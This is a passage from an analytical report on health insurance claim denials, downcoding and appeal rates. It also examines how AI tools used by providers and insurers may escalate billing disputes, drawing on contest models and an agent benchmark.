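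The AHA says insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal, but its fact sheet doesn't give a reversal rate, and such a rate would leave out the visits that doctors didn't contest. To measure how often downcoding is wrong, independent coders would need to grade the notes from a random sample of downcoded visits.

Cigna may already have evidence of how often it flags the wrong doctors. It reviews flagged doctors periodically and can remove those who code correctly, so the number removed would give a rough estimate.

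## How often claims are denied, appealed and overturned

Figures on outright denials are better than those on downcoding, but some count authorization requests and others count claims for payment. The same knee operation can appear in both. An insurer that refuses many operations in advance may have fewer claims left to refuse, so neither denial rate alone shows how strict an insurer is.

### Authorization requests

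Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The widely quoted appeal and success rates of 12% and 82%, which PHTI repeats, are for 2023.

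Denial rates differ partly because insurers require authorization for different things. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth handled one. Each company therefore denied about 13 requests per 100 members. Centene had many requests and a high denial rate, so it denied about 36 per 100 members.

Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of authorization requests in fiscal year 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate. But it required authorization for only a short list of services, many with a history of overuse, and received about two requests per 100 people. It therefore issued roughly one denial for every 200 people.

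CMS does not yet routinely collect Medicare Advantage figures by type of care. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) gathered them for care after a hospital stay, using decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024. The results appeared in HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* and HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) puts them side by side:

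| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company that uses nH Predict, handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors. It also denied more than the others at the other two types of facility: 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

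UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict at those two types of facility. If that is true, something else must explain the high denial rates there, such as the reviewers' instructions or the mix of patients, and it might also explain some of the denials at skilled nursing facilities. But these figures cover requests for admission, while the lawsuit over nH Predict is mainly about when insurers stopped paying for a stay.

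Insurers objected to the reports. In MedCity News (2026), their trade group AHIP said the inspectors had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of this care. Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, said plans had eliminated about 6.5 million authorizations across all markets since 2024. Dropping requirements spares doctors paperwork, but it could raise the denial rate among the remaining requests if insurers stop requiring authorization for care they almost always approve.

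### Claims for payment

In 2024, insurers selling marketplace plans through HealthCare.gov denied 19% of in-network claims, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Individual insurers' rates ranged from 3% to 36%. The average was 20% when out-of-network claims were included. Members appealed about 0.3% of the in-network denials and lost about two-thirds of those appeals.

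The average for 2023 was similar. Early coverage, such as TechTarget's *HealthCare.gov's 2023 in-network claim denial rate hit 1 in 5*, reported denial rates from 1% to 54%, but Lo, Long and colleagues later updated their analysis, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025), with corrected federal data.

Medical necessity, or whether the patient needed the care, made up only 5% of the reasons insurers reported for in-network marketplace denials in 2024. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, made up 25%, and an unexplained "other" category made up 36%. Software that catches paperwork errors may therefore have more denials to prevent than software used to argue that care was medically necessary.

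KFF also reports a 16% denial rate for 2024, based on state insurance commissioners' data on individual and group plans. Most employer coverage has no comparable public data. Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that work for hospitals. These companies often count initial denials, including those the insurer later reverses.

Initial denial rates are much higher than final ones. *Insurance denial rates increased in 2025* (employercoverage) reports that commercial insurers initially denied 21% of inpatient claims from clients of the consultancy Kodiak Solutions in 2025, but the final denial rate was only 3%. Kodiak Solutions put the initial denial rate across all types of claim and insurer at 11.81% in 2024.

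Premier's *Claims Adjudication Costs Providers $25.7 Billion* gives an initial denial rate of nearly 15% for 2023, based on a voluntary survey covering 280 hospitals. Insurers eventually paid 68.6% of the denied claims, leaving a final denial rate of about 5%. Premier represents hospitals and sells them AI authorization software, so it has reasons to emphasize the problem.

In Premier's survey of 2022 claims, providers reported that traditional Medicare initially denied 8% of claims, compared with 14% to 17% for private insurers (cited in Weinreb and Landon, 2026, *Variation in medical claim denials*). Data from Kodiak Solutions show that Medicare Advantage denied claims at more than twice traditional Medicare's rate in 2025. A low denial rate isn't necessarily good, since traditional Medicare has long had problems with overuse and fraud.

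For their own analysis, Weinreb and Landon tracked 234 million 2019 claims in a database that more than 150 health plans supply, rather than relying on hospitals' estimates. They weighted each claim by its price under traditional Medicare.

| Year | Claims counted | Denied at first | Denied in the end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Commercial inpatient, Kodiak clients | 21% | 3% | employercoverage |
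| 2024 | Marketplace, in-network | Not reported | 19% | KFF |
| 2023 | Private insurers, Premier survey | About 15% | About 5% | Premier |
| 2022 | Private insurers, Premier survey | 14% to 17% | – | Weinreb and Landon |
| 2022 | Traditional Medicare, Premier survey | 8% | – | Weinreb and Landon |
| 2019 | Medicare Advantage, inpatient | 20.0% | 8.3% | Weinreb and Landon |
| 2019 | Commercial, inpatient | 14.9% | 4.1% | Weinreb and Landon |

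The marketplace rate looks out of line with the other final rates, partly because it includes prescription drugs. Another reason is that if a provider files a new claim instead of resubmitting a denied one, the original stays in the data as a denial even if the insurer pays the new claim.

### Have denials risen as AI spread?

The public data show no clear rise in denial rates. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 7.4% of authorization requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. On the marketplaces, the denial rate for in-network claims rose from a low of 14% in 2018 to 19% in 2023 and stayed there in 2024, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. That rate had already reached 17% by 2021, before language models were in common use.

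Hospital data from Kodiak show a modest increase in denials between 2024 and 2025. The median final denial rate rose from 2.5% to 2.7%, and initial denials on clinical grounds rose from 2.4% to 2.6%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025*. Final denials of inpatient claims rose more steeply, by more than 14% in relative terms, so a rate of 3% would have become about 3.4%.

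AHA (2024) cites data from the software company Strata showing that denials rose 55.7% for Medicare Advantage claims and 20.2% for commercial claims between 2022 and 2023. These increases are hard to reconcile with Premier's surveys, which found that private insurers initially denied about 15% of claims in both years. Strata may have counted the number or value of denials instead of the rate, and Premier surveyed a different group of hospitals each year.

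Providers also report more denials. In a 2025 survey by the credit reporting company Experian, 41% said insurers denied at least a tenth of their claims, up from 30% three years earlier. But half of them named missing or inaccurate data as a main cause, according to AJMC (2025), and many said they were short of staff. That suggests some of the rise could come from the providers' own errors.

AMS Solutions, which sells help with billing, partly blames insurers' machine learning for a rise in denials from 7.5% in 2023 to 9% (Pennic, 2026, *AMS Solutions Releases 2026 Benchmark Report on The State of Medical Billing*). None of these series records whether software influenced a decision, so even a clear rise wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Insurers might also deny more claims because hospitals are coding more aggressively.

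### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The table applies the 2024 rates to 1,000 denials of each kind.

| 1,000 denials of | Appealed | Overturned | Upheld | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage authorizations | 115 | 93 | 22 | 885 |
| Skilled nursing facility admissions | 180 | 171 | 9 | 820 |
| Marketplace claims, in-network | 3 | 1 | 2 | 997 |

In Medicare Advantage, about 115 of every 1,000 denials are appealed. Of those, 93 (81%) are overturned and 22 are upheld. If every overturned denial was a mistake and every upheld one was correct, the overall error rate depends on the 885 denials that nobody appealed. It is about 9% if all of those were correct, and 81% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. We can't determine from the appeals data where the true rate falls between those figures.

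The true rate could even be below 9%, because some appeals may succeed only on records that the insurer didn't have the first time.

An insurer may also reverse a denial on appeal to avoid an independent review. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its denial, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there can hurt the plan's star rating, Medicare's public measure of its quality. If few patients appeal, conceding may be safer than risking that loss.

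That might help explain why UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities. But if an insurer reverses almost every denial that patients appeal, its denials stand mainly because most patients don't appeal.

Overturn rates also have different denominators. Premier's 2023 overturn rate of about 70% is a share of all initial denials, including those that nobody contested. Weinreb and Landon also use all denials as the denominator, multiplying the share of denials appealed by the share of appeals won. By that definition, the overturn rate for Medicare Advantage authorization denials is 9%, compared with 81% when only appealed denials are counted.

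### What inspectors found in the files

Measuring how often denials are wrong requires reviewing a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a sample of denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. The sample included 250 denied prior authorization requests and 250 denied payments. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them.

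The inspectors estimated that 13% of the denied authorizations met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the denied payments met both those rules and the insurer's own billing rules. These are much better estimates of the error rate than any overturn rate, and no insurer, hospital or vendor produced them.

Appeals can't have corrected all of these mistakes. At the audit's rate, 130 of every 1,000 denied authorizations met the rules. Patients and providers appealed only 75 of every 1,000 denials in 2019, according to KFF. Even if all 75 were wrongful denials and every appeal succeeded, the other 55 wrongful denials would have stood unless the insurer reversed them without an appeal. The comparison is approximate because KFF's figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers for the whole year.

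Most of the wrongful payment denials happened because people overlooked something, such as a document, or because someone had programmed a claims system wrongly or failed to update it. Software that reads the whole file could prevent the oversights, but it could make the system errors worse by applying a bad rule to every claim.

Insurers wrongly denied many other authorization requests because they applied criteria that weren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. An AI tool that followed the insurer's criteria perfectly would have denied the same requests. Since 2024, federal rules have more explicitly prohibited Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare.

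The 2019 audit predates today's language models, and the inspectors' 2026 reports rely on denial and overturn rates, so none of them can show whether AI has made denials more or less accurate. The audit also didn't look at approvals, so it doesn't measure how often insurers paid for care that didn't meet the rules.

### When an appeal is worth the cost

If money is the only consideration, an appeal is worthwhile when

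chance of winning × sum at stake > cost of the appeal

*AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (Rediger, 2026) gives $25 as the average cost to a practice of reworking a denied claim. As in the earlier example, a doctor with a 50% chance of recovering $40 should not appeal at that cost, but she should if software cuts it to $2.

If an appeal costs $25, the doctor would need a better than 62.5% chance of winning to pursue the $40, but if it costs $2, she would need just over 5%. Cheap appeals therefore make it worthwhile to contest many cuts that she expects to be upheld.

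The cost of an appeal matters less when the disputed sum is large. An anaemia code can add $1,150 to a caesarean, and if an insurer disputes that amount, a $25 appeal is worthwhile for the hospital even with a 3% chance of winning. Hospitals already have good reason to contest these denials, so automation should increase appeals most for office visits and other small claims.

The actual cost of contesting a claim varies a good deal. Premier's hospitals spent an average of $57.23 per contested claim in 2023, up from $43.84 in 2022, according to Premier's *Trend Alert*. At that average, contesting a $40 denial would lose money even if the hospital were certain to win. Labour made up 90% of the cost, so software could reduce it greatly. Weinreb and Landon cite another study in which appeals cost about half of the revenue denied.

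As appeals take less work to file, the overturn rate should fall, because providers will start sending in weaker cases. Insurers might also respond to the easier appeals by becoming harder to persuade, which would lower the rate too. A falling overturn rate therefore wouldn't show that insurers had become more accurate.

Patients weigh appeals differently because they may be trying to get an operation, which matters to them far more than the cost of an appeal. But many don't know their appeal rights, and a free letter-writing tool won't help them if they don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults thought they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

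### What AI appeal tools do

Besides drafting authorization requests and appeals, AI tools can help providers prevent a denial by checking the claim before it goes out.

Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, built a system that estimates the chance of a denial, identifies what is driving the risk, and recalculates the risk after a possible fix, such as getting an authorization first. Its prediction model caught 76% of the claims that ended in a denial, and 80% of its warnings were right. But the claims were synthetic and the insurers' policies fictional, so the system may do much better or worse with a real insurer.

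Awan and Raza (2026) ran the most detailed test of AI-written authorization letters in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*. They gave three models 45 invented cases from five specialties, producing 135 letters. Each case included the diagnosis, requested treatment and patient history. The prompt left out the insurer's likely objection, to test whether the models would address it without being told.

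The letters were clinically strong, averaging between 11.7 and 12 points out of 12. They gave the right diagnoses, listed earlier treatments and explained why the patient needed the new one. The models differed most in anticipating objections. In the 16 cases where the insurer wanted proof that the patient had tried other treatments first, GPT-4o fully addressed the requirement in 8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.

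The letters were much weaker on administrative details. None of GPT-4o's letters included a billing code for the service, and only about half of the other models' letters did. Just 12 of the 135 specified how long the authorization should last. An insurer might return a letter without these details even if it agreed that the patient needed the treatment.

These gaps are probably easier to fix than bad clinical reasoning, because the practice's records usually contain the codes and software could insert them. The best models now available are also well ahead of all three tested here, but they would still need access to the practice's records and the insurer's current requirements.

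The clinical scores may be somewhat generous. Awan and Raza used an automated scorer, then corrected 62 scores upwards without systematically checking for scores that were too high. They reported finding no invented clinical facts, but they reviewed only five letters in detail, and the models had complete patient histories. Real charts are often incomplete or contradictory, which leaves more room for such errors.

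Awan and Raza didn't send any letters to insurers, so they couldn't measure whether better letters win more approvals. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning similar denials to AI-drafted or staff-written appeals, then comparing how much money each group of appeals recovered and how much it cost.

Patients have their own tools for disputing denials. A November 2025 Stateline article, republished by POZ, describes a free assistant from the nonprofit Counterforce Health that reads the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and outside medical research, and drafts an appeal. The company Sheer Health combines AI with human staff and charges patients who want it to handle the dispute for them.

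A well-written appeal letter may not help if the writer doesn't know about a coding error. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer wouldn't cover it. An appeal with his doctor failed, and so did a letter he drafted with a chatbot. Sheer Health then found a coding error in his records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later. The chatbot had presumably argued for the surgery without information about the error. Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School also warned that patients may not notice medical errors in an impressive letter.

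Vendors report much better results than these tests support. PHTI cites a pilot at Cleveland Clinic in which Optum Rx, UnitedHealth's pharmacy benefits business, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. Those figures come from the participants and are plausible for a tool that collects missing information before the insurer decides, but they don't show what would happen with harder clinical disputes or at other hospitals.

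Ensemble, which manages billing for hospitals, says its clients had an initial denial rate of 8.0% in 2025, compared with an industry benchmark of 11.8%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its clients may have had fewer denials before they hired it, or a different mix of insurers. Ensemble also says its clients wrote off 2.8% because of denials, below a benchmark of 3% to 5%. But Kodiak's median final denial rate that year was 2.7%, so if the two companies measure roughly the same thing, Ensemble's clients lost about the same share to denials as the typical hospital.

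## How automation on one side changes what the other side does

If software lets a clinic contest every $40 payment cut, the insurer has more appeals to answer. It could make fewer cuts or buy software to answer the appeals. Executives at hospitals and insurers say they are buying more software, and each side describes its purchases as a reaction to the other's.

### One move leads to the next

Suppose a hospital installs coding software, and more of its patients with a fever then receive a diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening condition that raises the hospital's payment. Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, described something similar at an investor conference, saying that in some places emergency patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis" (Roy and S K, Reuters, March 2026).

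Insurers respond to AI-assisted billing by checking more claims. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), Centene CEO Sarah London told investors in July 2025 that the company was adding AI to its payment checks because hospitals were adding it to their billing. She described this as a way of "keeping pace with all of that".

Insurers now deny or reduce more of the hospital's claims, so it automates its replies. Roy and S K report that Michael Marks, chief financial officer of the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, said the company uses AI because insurers are increasingly denying and underpaying claims. Smaller providers also automate. A partner at Renew Wellness, a physiotherapy chain, told Healthcare Brew that software had cut work on authorization requests and appeals from hours to minutes.

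When providers reply faster, insurers have more to read and can automate their own questions too. One provider at PHTI's January 2026 workshop said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

The insurer can also stop arguing over individual codes and pay less for all of them when the hospital's contract comes up for renewal. A health plan participant at the workshop said that costs would "explode unless we bring prices down". Lower prices then give the hospital another reason to code every stay as fully as it can.

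Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, expects the same pattern in prior authorization. In ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization*, he predicted that his software would tell him how to document a case for approval, and then "their AI is going to get even smarter and deny that".

London says Centene is reacting to hospitals, and Marks says HCA is reacting to insurers. Both could be right, but each has a reason to blame the other side. Hospitals were coding more intensively and Anthem was downcoding visits before either side had today's tools, so AI didn't start this cycle, but it could make each round faster and cheaper.

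### How a wrong denial becomes training data

Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on past denials may treat even the wrongful ones as correct, so past denials can shape future ones.

Suppose an insurer denies 100 requests for a treatment, and 40 of the denials are wrong. Patients appeal ten of those 40 and win eight. The insurer's records now contain 92 final denials, 32 of them wrong. A model trained on those records will learn to flag requests that resemble the 32. If reviewers deny the requests it flags, next year's records will contain more denials of the same kind, and the insurer may use those to train the next version.

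Some providers use tools that predict which appeals will succeed, and these tools may base the prediction on the insurer's past behavior. If the insurer has rarely reversed denials of a treatment, such a tool will advise the clinic not to appeal, and more wrong denials will stand. Mello and colleagues point out that this gives the insurer a perverse incentive to keep rejecting appeals.

Coding software could go wrong in a similar way. If it learns from the claims that insurers paid, a false anaemia code that nobody questioned will count as a success.

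Mello and colleagues describe the feedback from denials as a risk but don't measure it in any insurer's system. How serious it is depends on whether insurers train their models on their own past decisions or on cases that independent doctors have reviewed.

### A simple model of the contest

Economists model disputes like these as contests, in which each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize. *The theory of contests*, a survey by Corchón, includes litigation among its examples. The simplest model, Gordon Tullock's, shows how cheaper tools can fail to save anyone money.

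Suppose a clinic and an insurer dispute a sum V. The clinic makes x units of effort and the insurer makes y, where a unit might be a letter, a medical record or a question. The clinic's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, x/(x + y). Each unit costs c, so the clinic expects to end up with

V·x/(x + y) − c·x

The clinic keeps adding effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected winnings. Taking the derivative with respect to x gives the point where it stops:

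V·y/(x + y)² = c

The insurer faces the same problem with x and y swapped. Since their costs are equal, both sides choose the same effort. Setting y equal to x turns the condition into V/(4x) = c, so

x = V/(4c)

Each side therefore spends c·x = V/4, and together they spend half the sum in dispute.

For the $40 office visit, if a unit of effort costs $4, each side puts in 2.5 units and spends $10. If software halves the cost to $2, each side doubles its effort to 5 units, still spends $10, and still wins half the time.

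Both sides would be better off splitting the $40 without arguing, because each would keep $20 instead of $10. But if only the clinic stops arguing, the insurer can win all $40 with almost no effort.

Now suppose the clinic's cost per unit is c₁ and the insurer's is c₂. The two conditions become V·y/(x + y)² = c₁ and V·x/(x + y)² = c₂. Dividing one by the other gives y/x = c₁/c₂, so the side with cheaper effort makes more of it, and both sides spend the same amount. Adding the conditions gives a total effort of V/(c₁ + c₂). It follows that

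clinic's chance of winning = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)

spending by each side = V·c₁·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)²

The table applies these formulas to the $40 dispute. Both sides start by working by hand, then the clinic automates, and then the insurer does too.

| | Both by hand | Clinic automates | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's cost per unit | $4 | $1 | $1 |
| Insurer's cost per unit | $4 | $4 | $1 |
| Clinic's chance of winning | 50% | 80% | 50% |
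| Total units of effort | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Total spending | $20 (0.5V) | $12.80 (0.32V) | $20 (0.5V) |
| Clinic keeps, on average | $10 | $25.60 | $10 |
| Insurer keeps, on average | $10 | $1.60 | $10 |

Total spending falls when only the clinic has the software, because the insurer puts less effort into a dispute it will probably lose. Spending returns to $20 once the insurer also automates, but the two sides then put in four times as much effort as they did by hand.

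Automating leaves the clinic temporarily $15.60 better off. Of that, $12 comes from the insurer because the clinic wins more often, and the other $3.60 comes from spending less.

Suppose the software also costs each side $3 per dispute. The clinic would gain $15.60 by automating first, and the insurer would then gain $8.40 by automating too, so both buy it. Each side then keeps $7 instead of the $10 it kept when both worked by hand, but either would lose money by giving up the software alone.

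### What the model leaves out

The simple contest's most important omission is evidence about who is right. Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* models a judge or agency whose decision depends on the arguments, the merits of the case and chance. In this model, an additional argument is worth most in a close case, where it is most likely to change the result. The simple contest is the special case in which the merits favour neither side.

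In one contest model from Corchón's survey, each side starts with some chance of winning, which could reflect the evidence. If the clinic's starting chance is p, the amount in dispute is V, and the two sides have equal costs, each spends p(1 − p)V and the clinic still wins with probability p. A 50–50 dispute over $40 costs the two sides $20 in total, but the total falls to $7.20 if the records give the clinic a 90% chance. Software that makes the facts clearer therefore saves a good deal in this model, although making arguing cheaper saves nothing.

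In Hirshleifer and Osborne's model of lawsuits (*Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, 2001), the fairness of the outcome and the total cost both depend on how much the two sides' effort affects the result, compared with who was actually at fault.

Rules can also limit how much effort each side puts into a dispute. If the clinic and the insurer were each limited to 2.5 units of effort, cutting the cost per unit from $4 to $1 would reduce each side's spending from $10 to $2.50. Insurance appeals have a fixed number of levels, but that doesn't necessarily limit how many records an insurer can request or how much a provider can send.

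Real disputes probably stop earlier than the model predicts. In the model, the hospital spends about $288 disputing the $1,150 anaemia code. Premier's hospitals spent an average of about $57 per contested claim, although that average covers claims of all sizes.

The result also depends on how costs rise with effort. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives V/(2γ) as the total spending of two equal sides when cost grows as effort to the power γ. Together they spend half of V if each unit of effort costs the same as the last (γ = 1), and a quarter if cost grows with the square of effort (γ = 2).

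Human work may be closer to the second case, since a billing clerk can fit in one letter between other tasks but needs overtime to write twenty. With software, the twentieth letter costs about as much as the first. Replacing the clerk with software could therefore raise total spending on the $40 dispute from $10 to $20, even though each letter would cost less.

Cheaper effort can raise total spending in other models. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyzes many contestants competing for a limited number of awards, with costs that grow with the square of effort. In that model, halving the cost of effort doubles total spending. Tullock's result that cheaper effort saves nothing therefore doesn't hold for all contests, and the real outcome could be better or worse.

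The model also starts with an existing dispute. Katz notes that fixed costs keep many small grievances from reaching a court. When software lowers those costs, new disputes arise, in addition to any extra effort the parties put into disputes they would have had anyway.

A dispute tends to behave like the simple contest if the sum at stake is fixed, winning depends more on how much each side does than on which side is right, both sides can get the cheaper tools, and no rule stops either from adding another round. A disagreement over an ambiguous contract could meet all four conditions, but one that a single blood test can settle does not.

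*Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI* (2026) argues more broadly that AI tools that save effort or make information easier to see can improve results within the existing pattern of behaviour, but that changing the pattern requires changing the rules. The paper applies standard game theory and offers no new data.

### Whether early gains last

Dai and colleagues argue that providers will lose most of what they gain from AI scribes once insurers respond. Insurers can audit more, downcode visits or cut their base rates at the next contract negotiation.

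Suppose every clinic in a region bills half its visits at level 3, for $90, and half at level 4, for $130. Each earns $110,000 per 1,000 visits. Most of them then buy AI scribes, which raise the level 4 share to 60% and revenue to $114,000. At the next negotiation, the insurer cuts all its rates by 3.5%.

The clinics with scribes again earn about $110,000 and still have to pay for the software. A clinic that never bought a scribe now earns about $106,000 for the same work. Dai and colleagues worry about these late adopters, who miss the temporary gain but are still paid the lower rates that follow.

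Here the insurer removes the clinic's advantage by lowering the price, rather than by matching the clinic's effort as in the contest model. The outcome for the clinic is much the same, but the insurer doesn't have to dispute any claims.

Dai and colleagues reason from the payment rules and have no data on how quickly this happens. An insurer can't easily cut rates for a hospital system that dominates its region, and contracts often run for several years. Gains from coding can apparently last a long time if the response is too weak. Medicare has adjusted for coding in Medicare Advantage since well before AI scribes, yet MedPAC still attributed $40 billion in overpayments to coding in 2025.

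Blocking one way of raising revenue can also push providers toward another. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which hospitals can change their coding, choose their patients, delay care or put in less effort. When audits stopped the simulated hospitals from upcoding, their selection of easy patients more than doubled. Real hospitals face legal and ethical limits that the simulation may not capture, but if they did respond this way, an insurer that measured only coding would miss it.

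### When a complete file settles the dispute

AI may well reduce disputes rather than add to them. Many disputes arise from missing documents or wrong codes, which neither side gains much by arguing over. Mello and colleagues expect software to prevent the resulting denials by collecting the relevant records, writing up why the patient needs the treatment and checking that the request is complete.

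In Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, Anirban Gangopadhyay, a co-founder of the insurer Angle Health, said that his company mostly sees coding problems that providers fix when prompted. The marketplace data show a similar pattern, with administrative problems reported as a reason for denial five times as often as medical necessity.

PHTI's report separates these paperwork problems from clinical disagreements. Suppose a doctor requests a follow-up scan that meets the insurer's criteria, but the request leaves out an earlier result. Software can find the result, and the insurer can approve the scan at once. If the doctor requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer's guideline supports 12, software can get the 12 approved immediately, but the two sides may still disagree about the other six.

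Automation should therefore help most with the cheapest disputes. The workshop's participants also said it is often hard to tell at first which kind of request they are handling, because a data error can hide a clinical disagreement.

The best evidence on how providers respond to closer review predates language models. In 2011 Medicare greatly expanded a programme in which private firms audited hospital stays and reclaimed payment for those they judged unnecessary. The firms earned a share of the payments they corrected, and at the peak they audited 4% of admissions. Some firms audited much more aggressively than others. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between firms' territories.

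For each additional percentage point of admissions that a firm audited, hospitals were 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade software that checks whether care is medically necessary. About 59% of hospitals already had such software before the expansion. The same increase in audits cut admissions by about 2%.

Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits, mostly because hospitals stopped making admissions that the auditors might have rejected. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Their administrative costs rose by about 1.5% for each percentage-point increase in the audit rate. The rise lasted only about a year, although the audits continued until 2015, which fits a one-time investment better than a growing exchange of paperwork.

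Shi also looked for harm to patients. Under a rule introduced in 2013, emergency patients who arrived just after midnight were more likely to face an audit than those who arrived just before. Hospitals then admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, and the drop came mainly from hospitals that already had the checking software. The after-midnight patients were no more likely to return within 30 days, but return visits are a limited measure of health, so some harm could have gone unnoticed.

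The study confirms one part of the loop, that closer review led hospitals to buy software. But the software identified patients whom hospitals should not admit, so it prevented claims that auditors might have challenged. A tool that writes a stronger justification for the same admission would leave the claim in dispute.

The audits also differed from today's automated reviews in that people read each file and the number of audits fell sharply in 2014 and 2015. Hospitals contested the audits, and in August 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the reclaimed money to those that dropped their appeals.

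### What people report and what researchers have measured

Most of the evidence that AI is now causing escalation is testimony, including accounts of "bot wars" from participants in PHTI's workshop. Insurers at the workshop also said that coding intensity rose as soon as providers switched on AI tools. People still handle at least part of most authorization requests, so exchanges between two bots are unlikely to be the norm yet.

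PHTI's headline finding that AI "has not reduced overall system-level costs" overstates the evidence, which is only that nobody has yet shown a lower cost per claim. That could be because AI has saved nothing or because nobody has studied whether it has.

Sachin Jain, who runs the insurer SCAN Group, told Becker's that "the bots battling the bots is a real thing" and called the situation "absolute madness". His remark is more credible because insurers rarely criticize their own side's spending, but it is still one executive's impression.

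Dennis Laraway, Cleveland Clinic's finance chief, said insurers initially deny more than 15% of the clinic's claims, but under 2% remain denied after appeals. On those figures, insurers eventually pay at least 13 of every 15 claims they first refuse. This is strong evidence of wasted work at one hospital system, but Laraway gave no earlier figures for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI has increased the waste.

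Companies also expect large savings from AI. According to Roy and S K, UnitedHealth has said AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, HCA expects to save about $400 million that year, and Humana expects to save more than $100 million over a few years. These forecasts cover many uses of AI besides payment disputes. UnitedHealth also hoped to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, more than it expected to save that year, though some of the investment should pay off later.

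We also cannot add these figures together to get a saving for the whole system. If an insurer counts a refused payment as a saving, a hospital loses the same amount. HCA's savings could also include money it recovers from insurers, though the company describes them as cost savings.

The UCSF study is one of the few actual measurements. Doctors who got AI scribes billed more, but the share of their claims with a denial did not change. If insurers had already been responding strongly to AI-written notes, we would expect that share to have risen.

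That result is evidence against rapid escalation at one health system, but the data end in April 2025, six months before Cigna's downcoding policy took effect. An insurer that pays for a level 4 visit at the level 3 rate also might not record the reduction as a denial. To test for escalation directly, researchers would have to count the exchanges per claim and add up both sides' costs before and after each side adopted AI.

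### Running the two sides' agents against each other

A fully automated dispute would need AI agents that can take a case from the first request to a final decision. *χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do this. The researchers, led by a team at Actava AI, simulated 20 health care applications and gave each agent a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, medical policies and insurance rules.

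The 75 tasks covered preparing authorization requests for a provider, reviewing requests for an insurer and managing patients' care. The best agent completed 28% of them. The highest score was 29.3% on the provider's tasks and 41.3% on the insurer's. No agent completed more than 20% of all tasks on all three attempts at each task.

The agents rarely invented facts. More often they had the right evidence but misapplied the medical criteria, or they skipped a required final step, such as submitting the request.

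The researchers also ran a provider agent and an insurer agent against each other on 23 authorization cases, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for both. The success rate on these cases fell from 30.4% when the provider agent worked alone to zero with an agent on each side.

The joint test was harder to pass because both agents had to get everything right. GPT-5.5 had completed 32% of the insurer's tasks on its own. If the two agents' successes were independent, we would expect both to succeed in only about two of the 23 cases, so a score of zero isn't much worse than expected.

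The agents didn't send each other excessive numbers of messages. In 18 cases the insurer's side never reached the medical director's decision, and in two cases the provider's agent never submitted the request. Five cases required a conversation between the two sides' doctors, but neither agent asked for one in any of them. The agents started two such conversations in cases that didn't require them.

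Stronger models have come out since these tests, so today's agents would probably finish more cases. Chen and colleagues also had no strong human baseline, which makes it hard to say how far the agents fell short of experienced staff.

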